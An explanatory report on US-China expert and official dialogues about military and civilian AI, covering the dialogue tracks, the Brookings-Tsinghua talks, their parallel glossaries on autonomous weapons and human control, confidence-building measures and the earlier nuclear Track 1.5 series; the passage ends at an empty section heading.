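# US-China dialogues on artificial intelligence and the effect of one side publishing its policies

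## The channels, the documents and the terms

Since 2019, American and Chinese experts have met regularly to discuss how their countries use artificial intelligence (AI) in weapons and military decisions. Increasingly, they also discuss how to handle civilian AI systems that could do damage across borders. Officials have joined some of these meetings, and the two governments have also held their own talks, first in May 2024 and again from September 2026.

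The US Defense Department has published the rules its staff must follow when developing and using autonomous weapons. China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has published no comparable rules, although Chinese diplomats have submitted papers on the subject to the United Nations. Americans who favour publishing argue that open rules make their forces easier to predict and give negotiators something concrete to discuss. Sceptics answer that the United States gives away information and gets little in return.

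### Who sits in the room

Diplomats sort meetings into "tracks". In Track 1, serving officials on both sides speak for their governments and can commit them, within the limits of their instructions. Track 1 includes summits between presidents and the September 2026 agreement to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency Xinhua, announced the agreement at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington.

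Track 2 dialogues exclude serving officials. The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the term in 1981 for informal contact between members of hostile groups or nations. The participants are typically academics, retired officers and former officials. Most know their government's position well but, according to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), are not necessarily expected to defend it. They cannot commit a government to anything, but they can try out ideas on the other side and then brief officials at home, write a memo or publish an article. The longest-running Track 2 dialogue on military AI is between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

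Track 1.5 dialogues bring together outside experts and serving officials, who usually attend in a private capacity. Nothing said there binds a state, and an official can depart from the talking points to make a proposal that the ministry remains free to disown. The official also hears the other side's reaction directly and can report it back to the office, whereas a Track 2 group has to rely on intermediaries to do this.

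Some dialogues labelled Track 1.5 are lopsided in who attends. On 25 August 2026 the International Department of the Chinese Communist Party and the Asia Society, an American non-profit, hosted about 40 people in Beijing, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026). The topics included AI, trade, healthcare and food security. The Chinese participants included staff of government departments. Xinhua described the Americans as figures from the strategic and business community and mentioned no serving US official.

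Even Track 2 has no sharp boundary. The book *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* describes participants ranging from complete outsiders to people close to their governments to officials "acting in their private capacity". Talks can also change track. The Israeli-Palestinian contacts that led to the Oslo Accords of 1993 began as Track 2 and finished as Track 1.

### Confidence-building measures

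Much of what the AI talks have produced or proposed consists of confidence-building measures. These are steps, such as sharing information or giving notice, that reduce the risk of states misreading each other without limiting the weapons themselves. *Transparency and Confidence-Building*, from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), describes their aim as preventing or reducing "ambiguities and suspicions".

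Arms control goes further and limits weapons or forces, for instance with a ceiling on warheads. Verification means checking, through inspectors or satellites, that a state is doing what it promised, and it can accompany an arms control treaty or a confidence-building measure. Reassurance is the attempt to persuade a rival that one has no hostile intentions. A confidence-building measure can succeed without reassurance. For example, a general who learns three weeks ahead that 30,000 foreign troops will exercise near the border can conclude, when the troops appear, that they are probably there for the exercise, without believing that the neighbour is friendly.

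During the Cold War, each bloc worried that the other would use a large military exercise as cover for a surprise attack. On 1 August 1975, 35 states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed *The Helsinki Final Act* (1975) at the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE). They agreed to notify one another of exercises involving 25,000 or more troops, normally at least 21 days in advance, according to the OSCE, the conference's successor. Inviting foreign observers was voluntary, and the host decided how many came and on what conditions. By January 1976, Britain and its NATO allies had given notice of seven exercises and invited other countries to send observers, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, *HC Deb 28 January 1976 vol 904 c234W*, 1976).

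Later agreements tightened these terms. The Stockholm Document of 1986 lowered the threshold for notice to 13,000 troops, doubled the notice period to 42 days, made invitations to observers compulsory for larger exercises and gave states a right to inspect on the ground. The Vienna Document of 1990 added a yearly exchange of information about forces, major weapons and budgets. UNODA's *Military confidence building measures*, a repository of such steps for states to borrow from, suggests exchanging similar information on personnel, major weapon systems and the location of units. The Stockholm inspections added verification to what had begun as a voluntary arrangement, and the later documents restricted how often states could hold very large exercises, so these measures overlap somewhat with arms control.

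*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes a workshop hosted by OpenAI and a University of California laboratory. Its proposals include crisis hotlines, shared incident reports, and joint exercises in which each side probes AI models for weaknesses. Such measures are often voluntary and easier to modify or discard than treaties. The paper considers this an advantage because AI changes quickly and governments hesitate to stake their credibility on a formal treaty. But it also lets a government abandon a measure that becomes inconvenient.

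The definition that Shoker and colleagues use also allows a confidence-building measure to be unilateral. A state that publishes its rules for military AI without waiting for its rival has therefore taken such a measure, even if the rival gains no confidence from it.

### Five kinds of document

A comparison of American openness with Chinese silence needs to use the same kinds of document from each side, because a directive, a doctrine manual and a speech to the United Nations may all mention "human control" and still differ completely in whom they bind.

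| Kind | Who writes it | For whom | Binding force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy document | A department or its head | The state's own agencies | Staff must follow its rules until someone with authority changes or waives them | US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems (2012, revised 2023) |
| Doctrine | A military's own command | Commanders and troops | Authoritative on how to fight, with room for a commander's judgment | US Army Field Manual 3-0, *Operations* |
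| Strategy | A government or ministry | Agencies, industry and the public | Sets goals and priorities, with few rules that anyone could break | The Chinese State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan (2017) |
| Position paper | Usually diplomats | Other states | Does not necessarily bind the state's own forces | China's papers for UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons (2016 and 2018) |
| Readout | One government, after a meeting | The press, the public and other governments | None in itself; it gives one side's version | China's account of the Trump-Xi meeting of November 2026 |

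Directive 3000.09 requires designers to build autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A Pentagon programme manager has to show compliance with it, whereas China's position papers are not addressed to anyone who has to show compliance. In *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*, a 2022 commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the former Pentagon official Gregory Allen recalled that in 2016 and 2018 Chinese diplomats supported a ban on using lethal autonomous weapons but not on developing them. Meanwhile, he pointed out, Chinese companies, some of which the military controls, were building and exporting weapons that they advertised as capable of lethal autonomy. Building these weapons is consistent with the papers, which did not oppose development, but exporting them is harder to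 reconcile with the proposed ban on use, since customers presumably buy weapons to be able to use them.

Readouts need the most careful handling because two governments can describe the same conversation differently without either lying. President Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), reports no such agreement. It says Xi urged both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", and does not mention military action. Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described,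 since governments leave out of readouts what they prefer not to publicise. But only the American account includes a military commitment, and a television interview is a limited record of it.

In May 2026, too, the White House claimed after Trump's visit to China that the two sides had agreed on Iran and North Korea, but Chinese statements did not affirm this, as Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* noted. The two sides also use different names for the technology. In September the White House announced that the two presidents had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xinhua's bulletin that day used only "artificial intelligence", and in its November report Trump uses "super intelligence" while Xi uses "artificial intelligence".

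### Who speaks for each military

China's Foreign Ministry is part of the government, while the PLA belongs to the Communist Party and takes its orders from the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. The Ministry of National Defense mainly handles relations with foreign militaries and does not command troops. Xi heads both the diplomatic and military hierarchies, as state president and Party leader. A Chinese diplomat can therefore state the country's position on autonomous weapons in good faith but cannot order PLA units to follow it. A commitment that covers the PLA has to come from Xi, the Commission, or officers they have authorised.

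That is why Allen wanted the two militaries to talk directly. While he was director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Defense Department twice asked the PLA to discuss the risks of military AI. Both times the PLA refused to put the subject on the agenda, although Chinese officials and scholars were publicly calling for such a dialogue at the time. Allen was a party to the dispute and gives no dates for the refusals, so his account is better evidence that the PLA's conduct differed from the diplomats' language than of why it did.

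In the United States, the president is commander-in-chief, and orders go through the secretary of defense to commanders in the field. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, advises but does not command. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration has also called the Department of War since September 2025, writes the rules for its own forces and can explain them to foreign officers. The State Department negotiates with other countries. Because both departments belong to one government and answer to the same president, an American diplomat at the United Nations can speak for the armed forces more easily than a Chinese diplomat can.

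The official AI talks of 2026 have run largely through economic officials. Treasury Secretary Bessent has been the most visible American representative. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry announced the first round, which took place within the two countries' regular trade consultations. Neither the Treasury nor the Commerce Ministry commands soldiers, so any military promise made through this channel rests on the authority of the two presidents, and the Pentagon and the PLA would still have to turn it into orders.

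### The two risks

The talks address two dangers. The first is military escalation that neither government intends. Shoker and colleagues, following earlier work by the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, distinguish three ways it could happen. A system may malfunction. Leaders or operators may use a working system badly and inflame a crisis. Uncertainty about how an algorithm will behave may make it hard for a state to signal its intentions to an adversary. In Allen's example of a malfunction, a Chinese early-warning system wrongly reports an American surprise attack, and China starts a war with what it believes is a counterattack.

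The second danger comes from civilian AI, through misuse or loss of human control over a system. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* listed cyberattacks on hospitals, dams and electrical grids, and help with making dangerous pathogens. In May 2026 Bessent said the coming talks aimed to keep powerful models out of the hands of "non-state actors", according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter survey of Chinese opinion. By November the agenda had widened, and Bessent expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and ways of keeping human judgment in command, as *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported.

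The two dangers can also combine. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, warned in May 2026 that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. A fault in a civilian system could then start a military crisis. A channel for reporting incidents would help with both dangers.

### Main dates

- 2019: Brookings and CISS begin their Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security.
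- May 2024: American and Chinese officials hold their first government-to-government talks on AI.
- November 2024: Presidents Joe Biden and Xi affirm that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- May 2026: Trump and Xi agree to open a new official dialogue, after two years without one.
- September 2026: Officials hold the first round, and the presidents agree on a channel for AI incidents.
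- November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen, and Bessent reports an agreement on human involvement in major military action.

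## How the Brookings-Tsinghua Track 2 dialogue works

The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue grew out of a July 2019 session on AI and its governance at the World Peace Forum, Tsinghua University's yearly security conference in Beijing. Afterwards Brookings approached Fu Ying, the chair of CISS and a former vice foreign minister, about holding talks on AI and national security, as Xiao Qian recalled in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), a panel discussion among participants in the dialogue. Fu and John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general who was then president of Brookings, led the first round in Beijing in October 2019.

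Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue while at Brookings, told the panel that talk of an AI arms race had worried the founders. AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, had shown how fast AI was improving, and the two countries had hardly any way to ask each other what they were building. The founders feared that each country might arm because the other did, until the two stumbled into a war that neither wanted. They started with two countries because, in Meserole's reading of history, the norms against spreading nuclear weapons began between two countries and later spread to others.

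The meetings have had private funding from the Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, and the Minderoo Foundation, the charity of the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest. Forrest also takes part, and gave closing remarks at the twelfth round, according to CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII* (2025).

By January 2025 Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense for policy, had led the American team for about two years. His colleagues have included Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution; Michael Sellitto of the AI company Anthropic; and a former head of AI testing for the US Air Force. The Chinese team draws on a pool of more than 20 scholars, lawyers, engineers and retired officers, who also meet among themselves between rounds. Attendance from both countries rose from more than 30 people in Bali in June 2024 (CISS, 2024)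 to over 40 in Munich in February 2026 (CISS, 2026).

Kahl counted 11 rounds by January 2025. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports 14 by June 2026. The table lists the rounds whose subjects the organisers have described. Its first three rows are based on *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020), and the Dubai row is based on *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (CISS, 2025).

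| Round | Date | Place | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | October 2019 | Beijing | Off-limits targets and data for AI weapons, human oversight, international norms |
| 2 | February 2020 | Munich | The same |
| 3 | October 2020 | Online | The same |
| 9 | February 2024 | Munich | The first six glossary terms |
| 10 | June 2024 | Bali | 23 terms, AI companies, the new official talks, a crisis simulation |
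| 12 | February 2025 | Munich | Catastrophic risks, ways of ranking risks, AI in command systems |
| 13 | November 2025 | Dubai | Risk tiers, loss of control, non-state actors, AI and nuclear weapons |
| 14 | February 2026 | Munich | Loss of control, risk tiers, misuse by non-state actors, biological security |

### Silence, memos and games

The participants published nothing for the first 14 months because, as Fu and Allen wrote in December 2020, the two sides had agreed to keep the discussions confidential until then. Meserole later remembered the silence as lasting a few years, but the date of their article contradicts this. Experts who expect to be quoted have good reason to repeat the official line, since their superiors will read what they said. Meserole thought that privacy had eased this pressure and helped the two teams trust each other. Brookings said in 2024 that the organisers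 had worked discreetly partly to help the two governments gain the confidence to take up the subject themselves. The drawback is that nobody outside the room can check what anyone said in it.

Before the early rounds, the two teams exchanged memos. Meserole thought the most valuable were those on failure modes, the ways an AI system can go wrong. The memos remain private, but Fu and Allen's article suggests the kinds of failure they covered. Systems that learn from data fail in ways their makers do not expect. An enemy can corrupt the data so that a system mistakes civilian targets for military ones. Software can also react so quickly that a clash escalates before anyone intervenes.

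The memos were meant to weaken an argument for fielding military AI quickly. Suppose an American planner believes that Chinese engineers do not know how easily an image-recognition system can mistake a bus for a missile launcher. The planner then expects China to field such systems without much testing. Because testing takes time, the planner proposes cutting American tests to keep up. If a Chinese planner reasons the same way about the Americans, both countries skip the tests even though both know the danger. A memo in which Chinese experts correctly describe the fault contradicts the American planner's belief. Meserole believed the memos had helped participants answer people who wanted to rush military AI into service.

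They probably answered only part of the argument. A good memo can show that the Chinese experts understand a fault, but not that the PLA tests for it. An army that fears falling behind may also field a weapon it knows is unreliable.

The memos matter more because the two governments publish so unequally. When a journalist asked the 2025 panel to compare the two countries' approaches to military AI, Schneider replied that the United States had already distributed and discussed its policies, while the participants were "still waiting" for Chinese ones. With the memos, the two sides exchange the same kind of text, written by people of similar standing, without the PLA having to publish anything. But the Chinese authors can only explain how AI fails, and American readers still do not learn what rules PLA units follow.

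In *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨*, a Chinese-language paper on the militarisation of AI, the CISS researcher Zhu (2021) proposed going further and exchanging translated official documents. For the American side, Zhu suggested the Defense Department's ethical principles for AI and its guidelines for implementing them. The Chinese documents were two sets of general AI principles and a position paper for the United Nations, none of them a PLA policy document. The exchange would have been useful to both sides, but the Americans would have learned less about the other military than the Chinese would.

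Xiao and Zhu (2024) explained in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that the teams invented scenarios to discuss because there were so few known cases of military AI in use. Some scenarios concerned lethal and non-lethal autonomous weapons, others autonomous systems in space or the deep ocean, and others large language models that advise commanders in battle.

Schneider wrote many of the scenarios so that nobody could tell which country was acting. If a Chinese drone hits an American ship, the Chinese participants are likely to defend the drone and the Americans to demand an apology. If the drone belongs to an unnamed state, both teams can discuss what its owner should disclose and how the victim could tell an accident from an attack. Even the first scenarios included nuclear weapons, and Schneider was surprised that the participants were ready to discuss them.

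Another Track 2 series, apparently separate from this one, met in Thailand in May 2024 and has used the same device, with countries called Green-Land and Blue-Land. In DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, a former senior US official described a case in which one country's weapon kills the other's pilot because of a faulty algorithm. The players quickly saw that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the weapon's owner had already done extensive work on safety standards and transparency. The official thought this had convinced the Chinese participants that general principles were not enough.

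The two teams in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue have taken turns writing the scenarios. Schneider found their choice of subjects revealing, because each team wrote about the dangers that worried it most, and these were not always the same.

When the participants could meet in person, the scenarios became games, with Chinese and American players on the same team. In one kind, they had to work out how to stop a conventional war from escalating after an AI system made a mistake. Players who share a problem have less reason to argue their country's case, and they can see how their foreign colleagues reason. Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity specialist on the Chinese team, said the games had clarified that AI gives commanders better information faster but also creates new uncertainties that can lead to escalation. Lu recalled that almost everyone insisted on keeping a human in the loop.

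This agreement is weak evidence about what the two countries would do. Schneider explained that she built the games around dangers the countries share, although a designer could equally build them around competition. The players in an accident scenario all want to avoid the accident. A harder test would be whether players still insisted on human approval before weapons fire when one side could gain an advantage by not waiting for it.

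Meserole also credited the dinners and the conversations between sessions. The first two rounds took place just before the Covid pandemic forced the talks online, so the participants already knew one another by then. The organisers still hold these dinners. After one in Munich in 2025, Xue Lan, who heads a Tsinghua institute on AI governance, described China's AI industry and took questions.

### Two glossaries

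The two teams discovered early on that they meant different things by basic words. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, ran into the same problem in the other Track 2 series. He told DefenseScoop that Americans said "system" where the Chinese said "platform", and that the two sides understood their differences over autonomous weapons only once they had "put things down in print".

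In 2022 the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain published a joint glossary of nuclear terms, after what Xiao described as ten years of difficult discussions. This encouraged Xiao, who reasoned that if five nuclear powers could produce a glossary on so sensitive a subject, the United States and China could attempt one for AI. Zhu had already proposed an AI glossary in December 2021, modelled on an older US-Chinese glossary of nuclear security terms.

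Each team began by reviewing how scholars in its own country defined the main terms. Zhu found few differences overall but clear disagreement on some individual words. By the Munich round of February 2024, a working group had six terms ready for discussion, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". The teams compared the definitions published by their own governments' agencies. In Bali that June, they went through 23 terms. They published the results in August 2024 and have since added to them. Before the first additions, in March 2025, the two sides proposed 20 terms related to AI risk and each defined nine of them, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

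The two sides published separate glossaries with different definitions. The American text is Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), which describes the pair as "parallel glossaries", and the Chinese text is CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). Yet China Daily, paraphrasing Kahl, reported a "shared glossary", and Xiao and Zhu wrote that the two sides had reached consensus on 25 terms. The consensus seems to have covered which terms to define more than how to define them. Publishing separate definitions was a departure from the project's nuclear model, which Xiao called a joint glossary. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, said the aim was to make each side's view clear, and that a definition vague enough for both to sign would have hidden it.

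The glossaries reflect the difference in what the two governments publish. For "autonomous weapons", the American experts could quote Directive 3000.09, under which a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human input. An engineer can use this definition to determine whether a particular weapon is autonomous. The Chinese experts used a 2011 PLA dictionary for some general military terms, but for "autonomous weapons" they quoted a paper that Chinese diplomats had submitted to the United Nations in 2022. The quoted passage argues that states should ban some of these weapons and regulate others, but it does not define the term.

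"Meaningful human control" shows how far two reasonable definitions can diverge. The American version has three parts:

- The operator makes an informed and conscious decision to use the weapon.
- The operator knows enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to be sure that the attack is lawful.
- The makers have designed and tested the weapon, and the military has trained the operator, so that the control is effective.

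The Chinese experts noted that the phrase "is not an official military term" and comes from academic papers. They took it to mean that a human confirms the weapon's actions at critical points, such as when it verifies a target and before it strikes, so the decision never rests on sensors or software alone.

An operator might launch a thoroughly tested drone to destroy enemy radars in a stretch of desert, knowing that there are no civilians in the area. If the drone then finds and attacks a radar by itself, this could satisfy the American definition, because the human made an informed decision at launch. It would fail the Chinese one, because nobody confirmed the target before the strike. An operator who presses "confirm" on a screen every few seconds, without time to look at the pictures, would meet the letter of the Chinese definition but fail the American one.

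The two governments could therefore sign a statement about human control and expect different things from each other's weapons. Neither side's definition is official. The Chinese experts made clear that they were not quoting a military rule, so their wording does not show that the PLA is stricter about the moment of attack. The American definition comes from a paper by the scholars Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, while the Pentagon's directive requires human "judgment" rather than "control".

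Some Chinese participants are aware of the weakness in a rule that counts confirmations. Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* includes an exchange between members of both delegations, in which Sun Chenghao, a CISS fellow, observed that in many systems that supposedly keep a human in charge, the human only gives formal approval and has little real chance to intervene.

### What worked and what stalled

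Almost everything known about the dialogue comes from people who organised, attended or funded it. Even the South China Morning Post's coverage of the first three rounds drew on a transcript of a speech by Fu. Participants have reasons to speak well of a process they have spent years on, so their admissions of failure deserve more weight than their praise. The glossaries are better evidence than either because anyone can compare them.

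By the end of 2020 the experts had agreed that AI weapons should comply with international law, including the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, and should operate under appropriate human oversight. Both governments already said they accepted the laws of war, so the first point was a small concession. Later the teams agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, a principle that Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024. Xiao told the 2025 panel that the dialogue had met its original objectives by building understanding and trust among the experts, but conceded that tension between the two countries had made progress difficult and somewhat limited.

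Confidence-building measures proved harder. Xiao and Zhu described the teams' work on them as exploratory and the whole project as advancing "haltingly". They blamed declining trust, military confrontation and technological competition. Xiao said that sometimes, the more sanctions Washington announced, the harder it became to hold talks. In the exchange that Sisson published, Xiao added that Beijing regarded US export controls and the blacklisting of Chinese companies as attempts to contain China's development of AI, and that the resulting mistrust had "severely narrowed the space for dialogue".

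In that exchange, Kahl described an obstacle that would remain even if Washington lifted every sanction. An observer can count missiles but cannot easily tell whether a drone contains AI, and the same software may run on civilian and military networks. An inspection thorough enough to settle the question could expose weaknesses and secrets that neither military wants the other to see. Kahl proposed smaller steps, such as exchanging principles for testing military AI without handing over any code, or drawing up a common classification of failure modes and incidents, the subject of the early memos, that both governments could use.

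The agenda has moved away from limits on weapons. In 2019 and 2020 the experts discussed whether some targets and some kinds of training data should be off limits to military AI, and whether there should be "AI-free zones". CISS's reports on four rounds between June 2024 and February 2026 mention none of these and focus instead on terminology, ranking risks, humans losing control of AI, and its misuse by terrorists and other non-state actors. The early questions may have proved too difficult, but powerful civilian models had also created dangers that hardly anyone discussed in 2019. Xiao and Zhu expected general AI governance to be easier for the two governments to discuss than military AI, and the experts may have found the same.

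The participants also disagree about what the talks depend on. Xiao wrote that rebuilding basic trust was "the only viable path forward". David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a member of the American team, argued in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that the dialogue rests on mutual interest, because the two governments do not trust each other on these questions. The teams kept meeting about twice a year while relations deteriorated, which supports Edelman. The results give Xiao's view some support, since mutual interest alone led the experts to compare definitions but has not yet led them to announce a confidence-building measure for the two militaries.

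On the same podcast, Hass described the progress as "very jagged", with rounds that seemed to achieve nothing followed by sudden advances. That may be accurate, but it is hard to test because a supporter could say the same of almost any dialogue that had not collapsed.

### How independent the delegates are

The Chinese working group that wrote the glossary had 14 members. Two were professors at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, and two were retired senior colonels who had worked at the PLA's National Defense University. One of the Chinese speakers in Bali came from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, which Western researchers generally link to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Brookings and CISS have both invited official observers and sent summary reports to their governments. In these respects the dialogue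 comes close to Track 1.5, although the organisers call it Track 2.

Chinese participants also stay near their government's positions in print. In a 2020 essay, Fu wrote that "China is ready to work with the U.S." on AI governance. Zhu accused the United States of putting AI on aircraft that can carry nuclear weapons, and praised China's handling of its own arsenal. In their essays, Fu, Zhu and Xiao criticize no government's policies except Washington's. Hass, by contrast, called the Biden administration's 2024 talks with China "shambolic" and said that diplomats had not prepared them properly.

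However, the American team has ties to its own government too. Kahl had recently held one of the Pentagon's most senior civilian posts, and an American who helped chair the glossary session in Bali worked at the Pentagon's National Defense University. Chinese delegates also sometimes disagree with one another in public. On the 2025 panel Lu, speaking personally, doubted that current methods would lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or surpasses human cognitive abilities. Xiao replied that some Chinese scientists strongly believed the opposite. The Chinese experts also went beyond official vocabulary when they defined "meaningful human control", and Xiao thought academics should study questions that the government was not yet ready to discuss directly.

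These examples show that Chinese delegates have some freedom on technical questions and forecasts, where Beijing may have no fixed position. They do not show that a delegate can contradict the PLA on how it should use AI. Much stronger evidence would be a Chinese participant publicly criticising a PLA practice or rejecting a position China had taken at the United Nations, but the published accounts of this dialogue contain no such case. Delegates may well be franker in private, though outsiders can learn this only from the participants themselves.

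Close ties to government have drawbacks, but they also help, because a scholar whom no official listens to could speak freely and change nothing. But Edelman's defence of Track 2 also depends on some distance from government. Officials rarely have time for long studies, and they can adopt an idea from the talks or deny any connection with it. The former official who spoke to DefenseScoop assumed that somebody at every meeting was collecting information on the Americans. The official did not mind, because the Americans wanted their message to reach Beijing and an intelligence report would get it there faster.

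Guest and Williams (2024) warned in *Topics for track IIs* that talks about advanced AI might inadvertently spread knowledge of how to build dangerous systems or reveal what a country's systems can do. This is a reason to choose subjects carefully, and failure modes need particular care. A general account of how image recognition goes wrong helps both sides avoid accidents, but the PLA could use a list of faults in a particular American drone to defeat it.

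## Track 1.5 meetings and dialogues on civilian AI

Track 1.5 meetings include serving officials, who are mostly absent from the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue. These officials can report directly to their ministries and tell the experts things that only an insider knows. However, they also bring talking points, and their superiors can stop them from attending when relations worsen. The fullest record of these effects comes from a 15-year series of meetings on nuclear weapons.

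### The nuclear talks, 2004 to 2019

American and Chinese nuclear specialists met 22 times, half the time in Beijing and half in Hawaii, according to *Taking Stock* (Roberts, 2020), a collection of essays by participants. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency spent about $5 million on the series. Serving officials and officers attended in a private capacity alongside academics and retired generals, and the organisers asked participants not to quote each other by name.

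Santoro and Gromoll, who had both taken part in the talks, recalled in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (2020) that in the first years the Chinese arrived with "stilted, pre-cooked talking points", especially on Taiwan. They thought it took three to five years of meeting the same people before Chinese delegates would admit that Beijing was reviewing or debating a policy. From the late 2000s, the Chinese also began to contradict one another in front of the Americans.

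Officers from the PLA's nuclear missile force did not attend the Track 1.5 meetings at first. In 2009 they sat along the back wall and rarely spoke. Later they moved to the table and presented papers on the force's strategy and operations, access that only a Track 1.5 meeting could offer.

Working out the vocabulary took another four to five years. The Chinese associated "deterrence" with blackmail, so they looked alarmed when an American spoke of strengthening it. The Americans used "strategic stability" to mean a situation in which neither side gains by using nuclear weapons or racing to build more. The Chinese took it to mean the whole balance of power, and wondered whether Washington wanted to stop China's rise.

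In *Taking Stock*, Yao Yunzhu, a retired PLA major general, described what each side had learned. After several rounds of dialogue, the Americans stopped disputing the sincerity of China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first, though they still doubted it would hold in extreme circumstances. The Chinese learned that the United States could refuse to make the same promise without planning to strike first.

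The United States publishes a Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out what its nuclear weapons are for, and the participants used successive reviews as the basis for discussion. China published almost nothing about its nuclear programmes, so the Americans explained much more than the Chinese did. Santoro and Gromoll still judged the exchange worthwhile, because most of what the Americans explained was already public, while the Chinese papers and private conversations contained information that was not. Santoro had helped organise the talks and had some reason to defend them, but explaining a public document does reveal little.

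Washington lost some leverage by publishing its policies. It offered a detailed briefing on the 2010 review only in official talks, partly to push Beijing into holding them. Beijing declined, and Santoro and Gromoll thought the Chinese were confident they could get the information elsewhere.

The US government had always wanted the series to lead to official talks. The Chinese government resisted, partly because it expected pressure to reveal more about its forces. After repeated American requests, Chinese participants began to argue that official talks were unnecessary because the Track 1.5 dialogue was going so well.

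In 2018 the Chinese postponed the Beijing round, citing new US sanctions on the PLA's weapons development department and its head. Yao added that visas had become harder to get and that officials had harassed several Chinese participants at American airports. No missile-force officers came to Hawaii in 2019. The American sponsor gave the Chinese until March 2020 to schedule a Beijing round and ended the series when they did not.

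For most of its history the series had survived political disputes, including several over arms sales to Taiwan, so Track 1.5 talks can sometimes withstand them. But the talks needed both governments' cooperation, since Beijing could withhold its officers and Washington could withhold money and visas. Academics from the two countries still met in Beijing in the autumn of 2019, as the privately funded Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue was starting.

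The two governments briefly resumed official nuclear talks in November 2023, but these soon stalled, according to Dawn's *US, China hold first informal nuclear talks in 5 years, eyeing Taiwan*. Unofficial contact has since recovered somewhat. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), a Washington non-profit, reported that American participants at a recent dialogue on preventing nuclear accidents were invited to a Track 1.5 arms control forum in Changsha in 2026.

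### Beijing, August 2026

The day before the China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue of 25 August 2026, its American delegates met Wang Huning, who sits with Xi on the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's highest body, according to Xinhua's *Wang Huning meets US delegates attending third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue* (2026). Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu received them the same day, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced in *Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Meets with Co-Chair of Board of Trustees* (2026).

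The published accounts of these meetings are formulaic. Wang called for "a constructive China-US relationship of strategic stability", the Americans agreed in the same words, and the Chinese news site Newsgd used nearly the same phrase in its report on the dialogue itself. The Americans mentioned guarding against the risks of AI, and the participants called for more exchanges on it, but neither account includes a specific proposal. Xinhua similarly called a 2023 online meeting between the same two hosts "candid and constructive" without elaborating, as Jane Cai noted in the South China Morning Post.

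The closed sessions may have been more interesting than the readouts, but the nuclear specialists needed years of meetings on one subject before they moved beyond scripted positions. The Asia Society series, which began in 2023 according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026), has reached only its third dialogue and covers AI as one topic among several.

The timing also favoured politeness. Xi was due at the White House a month later, and Washington was considering a further 7.5% tariff on Chinese goods. *Weekly China Insight* (2026), a newsletter from the consultancy Kreab, interpreted that week's meetings as an effort to secure the summit despite such disputes. Delegates with that aim had little reason to press awkward questions, such as how the PLA tests its software.

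Apparently no serving US official attended, so the US government had to rely on what the delegates chose to report. In 2013, by contrast, USIP took Pentagon and State Department officials to two Track 1.5 dialogues in Beijing, expressly to get past official statements.

### Two civilian dialogues

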